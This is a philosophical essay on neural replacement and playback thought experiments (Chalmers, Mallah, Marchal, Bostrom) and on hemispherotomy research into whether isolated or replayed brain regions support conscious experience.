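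Chalmers replied to Bishop that the deletions would gradually destroy the robot's beliefs. Mallah also argues that a dualist could say the same about silicon. The chips would preserve Joe's behaviour but gradually destroy his beliefs, so he would have fewer and fewer beliefs to be wrong about. Mallah concludes that the fading qualia argument has no force.

This works only against people who think belief requires more than the right functional organization. Chalmers relies on a functional account of judgment, under which the chips preserve Joe's beliefs but the deletions do not preserve the robot's. A dualist who rejects that account can accept Mallah's suggestion, but must then explain how Joe can describe the game, answer questions about it and draw sensible conclusions while believing none of what he says.

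In the 2011 statement, Mallah goes further and calls neural replacement thought experiments "completely worthless". He argues that if the new components do not support consciousness, the remaining brain will by definition have partial consciousness, so these experiments cannot show which components do support it. The conditional is plausible, at least to anyone who accepts that experience can be partial, but it leaves open whether the new components support consciousness. Chalmers tries to settle that question by comparing how implausible the possible answers are. Mallah has made one answer more plausible, which is a reason to give Chalmers's argument less weight but not to dismiss it. Mallah's own argument also depends on a judgment of plausibility, since he rejects sudden loss of consciousness as implausible.

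### The inner observer

Mallah thinks the partial brain also refutes the idea of a "mind's eye", a single inner observer to whom all of a person's experiences appear. If there were one, he suggests, it would notice when something disappeared. In his account, no part of the brain observes all the experiences, and each part can keep working without detecting that another is gone.

The argument does not rule out an observer in a small region of the brain. If everything a person experienced took place there, surgeons could remove the rest of her brain, supply its signals and leave her experience complete. Her experience would start to shrink only when they reached that region. Mallah's premises imply that experience is gone by the end of the series, but not that it begins to shrink at the start. They do count against an indivisible observer made of many neurons, since surgeons could also remove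 that region one neuron at a time.

Someone who accepts a higher-order theory might also reject his example of the missing visual system. On one version of this theory, a person has a visual experience because her brain represents her as having one. If the areas that do this are intact and receive the usual signals, she might still experience red.

Mallah distinguishes the aspects of qualia that affect what people think and say from the further aspects, affecting nothing physical, that some dualists believe in. A partial brain without a visual system is wrong even about the aspects that affect thought and speech, so he argues that a normal brain could be wrong about the further ones, and that anyone who believes in them has the burden of proof. He admits that this does not show that normal brains are wrong. For example, the partial brain was mistaken about adding two-digit numbers, but the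 intact brain really did add them.

### Cortex cut off inside the skull

Surgeons already isolate large parts of living brains, though they do not supply the missing signals. In a hemispherotomy, which treats severe epilepsy in children, they cut the connections between diseased cortex and the rest of the brain to stop seizures from spreading. The isolated cortex stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply. The patient still lives and talks using the other hemisphere, but cannot tell us whether there is any experience in the isolated cortex.

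Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, analysed electrical recordings from the scalps of ten awake children. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region towards the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The first recording took place within a year before surgery, when the children were between 2 and 11 years old, and the second took place 7 to 35 months after surgery.

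After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles per second dominated the isolated cortex. The researchers also measured how steeply signal strength fell from slow frequencies to fast ones. A steeper fall usually goes with a lower level of consciousness. In all ten children, the fall was steeper over the isolated cortex than over the matching area on the other side. In a comparison with recordings from 44 healthy children, the connected side resembled wakefulness and the isolated cortex resembled the deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Nine of the ten values from the isolated cortex lay outside the range for wakefulness.

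The isolated cortex's activity differed from natural sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer, and it showed no spindles, which are short bursts that depend on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The other hemisphere had also lost its connections across the brain, but it kept those to the structures below the cortex, and its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the loss of input from those deeper structures was the main cause of the slow waves.

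They consider the pattern consistent with absent or reduced consciousness but advise caution. People sometimes have experiences during strong slow waves, for instance in Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition. The cortex was also diseased, and its activity was already slightly slower on average than the other side's before surgery. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, Marcello Massimini, the study's senior author, says that using slow waves as a sign of unconsciousness is "not watertight".

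The evidence from brain scans is less clear. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two patients and found that the isolated hemisphere still had its usual networks of regions with correlated activity, despite reduced blood flow. Scientific American reports similar results from a 26-patient study that had not yet been peer reviewed. But such networks also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

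For one of their two patients, Blauwblomme and colleagues used a computer program trained to distinguish minimally conscious adults from adults in a vegetative state. It gave a probability of 0.65 that the isolated hemisphere belonged with the minimally conscious group, and 0.96 for the healthy hemisphere. The patient attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages, so a program that could choose only between these two groups was a poor guide to his state. The researchers treat the result as only indicative.

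These patients differ from Mallah's partial brains because nobody supplies the missing signals. Both patients in the scanning study lost sight in half of the visual field and had weakness on one side of the body. If their remaining hemispheres had received the signals the missing hemispheres would have sent, the patients would have kept reporting a complete visual field. The operation therefore cannot show whether a person would fail to notice the loss of part of her experience.

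The isolated cortex doesn't match Mallah's case well either. In his series, whatever remains must work exactly as it would have in the intact brain, but the activity of this cortex changed and was still different months or years later. To reproduce his case, researchers would have to supply the cortex with everything it used to receive, including the signals from the thalamus and other deep structures that normally help keep it awake. The slow waves are not enough to tell whether cortex with all those signals would have experiences. If it did, it could not report them, because it would still have no connection to the muscles.

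## A brain with some parts live and some on playback

Chalmers answered Bishop by arguing that removing a system's unused dispositions would gradually destroy its beliefs, so it would no longer be a rational believer that could be wrong about its experience. Mallah objects that this answer fails if only areas that don't support belief lose their dispositions. Someone whose visual cortex ran on a recording could keep all her beliefs, including the belief that she was seeing. If the recording took away her visual experience, she would be making the kind of mistake that Chalmers finds implausible.

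### Ten seconds of recorded vision

Suppose the woman looks at her red apple for ten seconds while equipment drives every neuron in her visual cortex with a recording. The recording comes from an earlier look at the apple that matches this one exactly, down to the small eye movements she makes several times a second. The areas for belief, memory and speech are live, meaning they respond normally to whatever signals reach them. After five seconds she says, "I see a red apple."

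The equipment overwrites each neuron's voltage regardless of the signals the neuron receives. *Does neural computation feel like something?* calls this feedforward replay, as opposed to replay with a clamp.

Every neuron in her brain fires exactly when it would have fired without the equipment. The live areas receive their usual signals, so she forms the same beliefs, stores the same memories and says the same words. What changes is which parts of her brain depend on which others:

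| Dependency | During the recording |
|---|---|
| Visual cortex on the eyes | Lost |
| Neurons in the visual cortex on each other | Lost |
| Visual cortex on the rest of the brain | Lost |
| The rest of the brain on the visual cortex | Kept |
| The other areas on each other | Kept |

The loss in the third row is easy to overlook. Other areas normally send signals back to the visual cortex, for example when a person decides to concentrate on the apple's stalk. If she had decided to do this in this case, her visual cortex would not have responded.

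If she had turned to the window after four seconds, her visual cortex would have kept producing apple signals for another six, so she could not have seen the window. But she would have known that she had turned her head, and she could have noticed that something was wrong with what she seemed to see. She might have said, "That's odd, the apple is still in front of me." With her whole brain on playback, she could not have turned her head or made that remark.

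### What Chalmers can say about her belief

Chalmers could reply that a belief about what one sees depends on live links to vision. The apple on the table plays no part in making her say she sees one, and she would have said the same if it had been a lemon. So perhaps she no longer believes that she sees an apple.

This reply is weak, because a person who hallucinates an apple can believe that she sees one. Cutting the link to the apple makes her belief unreliable but doesn't remove it. She also believes that she is experiencing red, and that belief is about her experience, whether or not an apple is there.

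He could say instead that her mechanisms are impaired, so his claim about rational systems doesn't cover her. If the visual cortex is one of the mechanisms by which she knows what she is experiencing, the recording has impaired it, and she is more like a person with blindness denial than like Joe. However, Chalmers's reasons for calling Joe rational, such as Joe's sensible conversation, apply to her too. Unlike Joe, she is not a functional isomorph of a normal person, but it is unclear why that should excuse her mistake if all her reasoning is sound.

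Chalmers's best answer may be to accept that she experiences red. The principle of organizational invariance allows this, because it covers only functional isomorphs. The preprogrammed humanoid that he denied would be conscious had its entire series of brain states fixed. He can hold that playback in the visual cortex leaves experience unchanged, while playback throughout the brain destroys both belief and experience. Nobody at any stage in between would then be rational but badly wrong about their own experience.

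A comparison in *Does neural computation feel like something?* makes this answer more attractive. Glasses that turned everything green, or a recording played into the relay between the eyes and the cortex, would also prevent a person from responding to other colours. But neither would disrupt the computation behind the experience of green, so a functionalist would expect no change in the experience. Chalmers could treat the recording in the visual cortex as the same kind of interference, slightly later in the visual pathway.

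He would then have to say where the input ends and the person's own processing begins. If the visual cortex only supplies input to the areas that matter, surgeons could remove it, supply its signals themselves and leave her experience of red complete. Some higher-order theorists would accept this. Chalmers would find it harder to accept, because he suggests that colour experience may depend largely on a small area of the visual cortex.

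### Five verdicts on her experience

On the activity view, she sees the apple as usual, because none of her neurons has done anything different. But the same reasoning implies that a brain entirely on playback would also have the experience, and so would neurons scattered across the world. Someone who rejects that last conclusion can say that activity includes which neuron makes which other neuron fire. They must then accept that the woman's experience may have changed, because the equipment, rather than other visual neurons, now makes her visual neurons fire. The original causes would remain in place only if the clamp never injected any current.

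A second verdict is that only the live parts contribute to experience. The woman would hear the rain and think about the apple, but she would have no visual experience. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. She would be a partial zombie, conscious in some respects but talking about red without experiencing it. A reader commenting on *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* supports a similar verdict by comparing replayed brain activity to a record of someone playing music. But a record produces music even though nobody is playing, so the comparison works only if experience is like the playing rather than the sound.

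This verdict implies that she is wrong about something she is attending to, even though her reasoning is intact. It is hardest to accept when the equipment is a clamp that has nothing to correct, because switching on the clamp would then remove her visual experience without affecting a single cell.

Experience might instead end once a brain's sensitivity falls below some level. This would explain why putting one neuron on playback seems harmless but putting a whole brain on playback does not. The 2025 paper on the simulated replay suggests the effect on experience may depend on how many of a computation's possible states the replay rules out. However, any particular level would be arbitrary, as Mallah's *interlude partial brain thought* (2011) notes about thresholds in replacement cases generally.

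It is also unclear how to measure sensitivity. Suppose the scene could be in either of two states each second, and the recording is right only if it matches the scene every second. The recording would be right for one of the two possible scenes over one second, but for only one of 1,024 over ten seconds. Whether the same brain is above the threshold could therefore depend on the length of time over which sensitivity is measured.

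A fourth verdict is that the outcome depends on which part is on playback. *Does neural computation feel like something?* distinguishes core computations, which affect experience when altered, from auxiliary ones, which don't. Playback in a region that regulates the heartbeat, for example, would presumably leave the apple looking the same. Evidence from brain damage can help identify the regions that matter for vision, but it doesn't show what happens when a region sends its normal signals from a recording, because damage stops those signals. We would therefore still need another view to work out what playback does in the regions where it might matter.

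Finally, there may be no determinate fact about what she experiences. The reader who used the record analogy attributes this kind of view to the blogger, because the answer depends on what one requires before calling something consciousness. People developed the concept of experience for brains whose parts all respond to each other, so it may not settle every unusual case.

It is easier to accept that this is only a question about words when the experience is of an apple than when it is of pain. If the recording were of ten seconds of agony, whether the playback hurt would seem to be more than a question about words. Bostrom (2006) makes a similar point in *Quantity of experience* about whether two brains in identical states have one experience or two. Someone deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain needs to know whether the copy would add to the suffering, and a convention about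 words wouldn't settle that. This explains why people want an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one.

### One neuron or a whole lobe, a millisecond or a year

If even one neuron is on playback, the woman is no longer a functional isomorph of her normal self at the level of neurons. The principle of organizational invariance then implies nothing about her experience. She might still be an isomorph at a slightly coarser grain, if that neuron never affects how she would behave. In any case, it would be hard to believe that she had stopped seeing red.

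Someone who thinks that only live parts contribute can say that putting one neuron on playback removes no experience, because one neuron is too small to have its own. Bostrom makes a similar point about copying. He imagines duplicating each logic gate in a conscious computer and merging the two outputs before the next gate. He thinks this would not create a second experience, because a single gate's computation is far too simple. In his view, a second experience would begin to appear only when a large enough stretch of circuitry ran separately for long enough.

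By the same reasoning, the arrangement of the playback neurons could matter. If a thousand were scattered across the visual cortex, each would have mostly live neighbours, but a thousand together might form a whole circuit that no longer responded to anything. If a whole lobe is on playback, the live-parts verdict implies a large gap in her experience. It is less clear what the verdict implies when half the neurons in every circuit are on playback, because no region is then entirely live or entirely on playback.

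The recording's duration raises a similar problem. A neuron's electrical pulse lasts about a millisecond, and the neuron cannot fire again immediately afterwards. A one-millisecond recording would therefore rule out very little that the neuron could have done, and she could not have looked away in that time. Her vision might still vanish for that millisecond if experience depends on dispositions at each instant, but the interruption hardly matters if experience depends on what she could have done over several seconds. Anyone who holds the dispositional view has to choose a period, and the view itself doesn't determine how long it should be.

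A recording that matched for a whole year would have to anticipate everything she chose to look at. She would walk about, read and recognize her friends, and every belief she formed about what was in front of her would be true. There is a good case that she would not have *seen* anything that year, because seeing an object normally requires the object to affect what one sees. But she could still have had visual experiences of her friends, as in a hallucination that happened to match the world. The longer period makes it clearer that she has lost contact with her surroundings, but it does not settle what she experienced.

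### Real neurons on standby

In another version, a device sends the recorded signals to the rest of her brain while her visual neurons stay inactive. A detector compares the signals from her eyes with the script. At the first mismatch, the device puts the neurons into the right state and they take over. If she looked at the window, she would see it normally. This is the same design as Maudlin's Olympia, with neurons in place of the idle copies.

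The clamp with nothing to correct is the reverse, since there the recording is on standby. Setting these arrangements beside an ordinary visual cortex and a device with no backup gives four cases:

| Arrangement | Source of the signals while she looks at the apple | If she looked at the window |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cortex | Neurons | The neurons would respond to the window |
| Cortex with a clamp ready | Neurons | The clamp would force apple signals |
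| Device with neurons ready | Recording | The neurons would take over and respond |
| Device alone | Recording | The device would go on sending apple signals |

On the activity view, neither adding a clamp that injects no current nor adding neurons that stay silent changes her experience. If her experience depends instead on how she would respond to other scenes, the ordinary cortex is grouped with the device that has neurons ready, and the clamped cortex with the device alone.

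People who think that only live parts contribute have to decide whether a device with neurons on standby is live. If it is, connecting a set of silent neurons could restore her experience of red before any of them fired. If it isn't, being live must depend on how a part produces its responses as well as on whether it would respond correctly to every input. Chalmers can take this second option because he defines organization at a fine grain. At the level of individual neurons, a silent visual cortex beside a recording is not organized like a working one, even if the two would always send the same signals.

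### Switching between live tissue and a recording

Chalmers's switch alternated between a neural circuit and a working silicon copy. Suppose that it alternates between live tissue in a small colour area and a recording, while the woman attends to the apple. Some of his premises survive this change:

| Premise | Silicon copy | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the brain receives the same signals | True | True while the scene matches |
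| She forms no new belief that her experience has changed | True | True while the scene matches |
| The region is small enough for her to remain the same person | True | True |
| She is rational and paying attention | True | True, unless this requires a live colour area |
| Her functional organization stays the same | True | False |
| She would respond to other scenes as before | True | False |

If the recording produced no experience of red, the colour would disappear from her experience and return without her noticing. Chalmers's own argument therefore gives him a reason to say that she keeps experiencing red while the recording plays.

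He could reply that the recording damages her ability to notice changes. It does stop her from noticing if somebody swaps the apple for a lemon. But her live areas would still respond if the colour area sent different signals, which is how she would ordinarily notice a change in her experience. When the switch returns to live tissue, she has all her normal abilities again and remembers a constant red. Failing to notice a past gap would be less strange than failing to notice a present one, since people rarely notice the brief darkness when they blink. This would be a weaker explanation if the recording lasted several seconds.

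The argument does not extend to the whole brain. Suppose surgeons put her brain on playback a tenth at a time, starting with the sensory areas. At first, the live areas still support a rational person with beliefs about her experience. Once the recording reaches the areas for belief, Chalmers can say that her beliefs are disappearing and that nobody is left who ought to notice. The switch then gives no reason to think that experience survives.

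Mallah argues in his 2011 post that Bishop's argument is of the same kind as other replacement arguments. If those arguments show that experience must stay the same, he says, computationalism is false. The switch gives Chalmers a reason to think that visual experience can survive without live processing in the colour area, which is a problem for anyone who identifies the experience of red with that processing. But it does not show that experience could survive without any live processing.

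### Signals that match by luck

The recorded signals come from an earlier experience of the apple, but the same signals could arise by chance. In *MGA 1*, a post to an online mailing list, Marchal (2008) describes Alice, who has an artificial brain made of logic gates. During a mathematics exam, one gate breaks and fails to send its signal, but by luck a particle from an ancient cosmic explosion triggers the next gate at the right moment. Marchal then imagines thousands of broken gates, and finally a brain in which every gate is broken but particles always supply the missing signals. He asks whether Alice is a zombie during the exam.

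Marchal thinks the particles would make no difference, if one assumes both that the right computation is enough for consciousness and that consciousness depends on physical activity. He argues that each gate receives signals but no information about where they come from. For the particles to make a difference, the gates would need a kind of prescience about what they were connected to. But a connection could matter even if no part can detect its absence, as with the tape recordings of a telephone call.

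Kory Heath replied on the list with a case where somebody throws a ball at Alice while all her gates are broken. She ducks, because the particles happen to move her body in the right way. Heath says she has not responded to the ball, since it did not cause her to duck. He thinks a materialist like Dennett should therefore call her unconscious, because responding in this sense is an important part of what such a materialist means by consciousness. Yet if gates break one at a time and luck always makes up for them, nothing in Alice notices a change. Heath finds it unsatisfactory to call her either conscious or unconscious, and concludes that something is wrong with the combination of materialism and mechanism, without saying what.

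His test gives a mixed result for the woman with the recorded visual cortex. If the recording happened to match an approaching ball, her live areas would respond to signals from the visual cortex and make her duck, but those signals would not be a response to the ball. The chain from the ball to her movement is broken at one point, whereas Alice's is broken everywhere.

Telmo Menezes added a variant in which the particles trigger only the neurons that control Alice's writing. She produces the right answers while almost nothing else happens in her brain. Marchal agrees that she would then be a zombie, though only by accident. He says the original Alice is different because her internal gates still go through their usual activity.

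Menezes's variant also works for part of a brain. Particles could supply the signals leaving the woman's visual cortex while the cells inside it stayed silent. Someone who holds the activity view might call her a partial zombie in this case, but not when the cells were firing from a recording. Someone who thinks only live parts contribute would call her one in both cases.

In *MGA 2*, the next step of the argument, Marchal (2008) removes the luck and says it was never relevant. This seems right if experience depends only on present activity, or on how the system would respond to other inputs. Lucky signals and recorded ones can produce the same activity, and neither respond to a change in the scene.

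Another member of the list, Jason Resch, thinks the past matters. He suggests that the particles carry no real information, because no earlier computation produced them. A recording has such a history, so on his view it might preserve something that the particles do not. If so, two brains could be in exactly the same state now and have different experiences because of where their signals came from. Chalmers's objection to letting a person's birthplace affect how she sees red would apply here too.

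### Less of the same experience

Bostrom considers a computer running a program that would produce experience on reliable hardware, but this computer's parts are all unreliable. For example, an AND gate should output 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom's gate gives the right output with probability 0.99, whatever its inputs. If a run used 1,000 such gates once each, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Bostrom asks what the computer experiences in a run where every part works correctly.

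He thinks the answer depends on why the parts are unreliable, and he uses Klein's dispositional account of computation to separate the cases:

| Source of unreliability | What happens in the lucky run | Does the computer run the program? |
|---|---|---|
| A chance device can disable a reliable gate | It never does | Yes |
| A chance device can disable a reliable gate | It sometimes does, but the random output is right | No |
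| The gate itself has only a probability of being right | It is always right | To some degree |

A chance device that never disables anything is like a clamp that never has to correct anything, and Klein's account would presumably treat the clamp as harmless too. A disabled gate that still has the right output is like one of Alice's broken gates.

The last row leads to Bostrom's conclusion. Suppose engineers gradually reduce the gates' reliability until their outputs no longer depend on their inputs. The computer runs the program at the start but not at the end. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience would stop at an exact level of reliability. It also would not disappear piece by piece, because all the gates are equally unreliable and there is no reason for one piece to disappear before another. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls while its quality stays the same. On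 this view, a system could have 0.85 of a mind, or a pain could fall from 1 unit to 0.3 units and feel no different.

Bostrom gives no formula for these quantities. One illustrative assumption is that quantity falls linearly from 1 when a gate is always right to 0 when it is right half the time. A 0.99 probability of being right would then give 0.98 of a mind, 0.925 would give 0.85, and 0.65 would give 0.3.

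Bostrom explains 0.3 units of pain through his comparison between one person in pain and two. The comparison assumes that identical brains have separate experiences, which he defends partly with an argument about an infinite universe. Every possible brain state would probably exist somewhere in such a universe. If identical brains shared one experience, nobody could add to the pain in the world, because a brain in the same state would already be feeling it somewhere else.

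The argument supports counting whole experiences separately, but it doesn't show that an experience can exist in part. Someone could accept the argument and say that in the intermediate cases it is indeterminate whether the program is running. Bostrom considers this and replies that fractions of a mind could be a way of making a vague concept more precise. If so, the fractions would partly reflect a decision about how to use the word "mind".

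It is also unclear why the quality has to stay the same. Every signal in the lucky run is correct, so nothing the computer does corresponds to a paler red, but the same is true of Joe. Someone who holds the activity view would reject the fractions, since a lucky run on unreliable gates can have the same activity as a run on reliable ones.

If the quantity of the woman's experience were reduced, the apple would still look bright red and the rain would still sound loud, but there would be less of both experiences. Her experience would be neither faded nor partial, so she would be right about what she was experiencing. This is why Bostrom thinks reduced quantity explains Joe's case more plausibly than fading does.

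This works only if the loss is even across the brain. Suppose that her visual cortex is unreliable enough to reduce the quantity of her experience of red to 0.3, while the rest of her brain is perfectly reliable. One way to describe the result is that there is 0.3 of a mind that experiences both the apple and the rain, and 0.7 of a mind that experiences only the rain but wrongly believes that it also sees red. Joe's surgeons could likewise replace one region at a time, and Bostrom's account would then imply the kind of false belief about one's own experience that it was meant to avoid.
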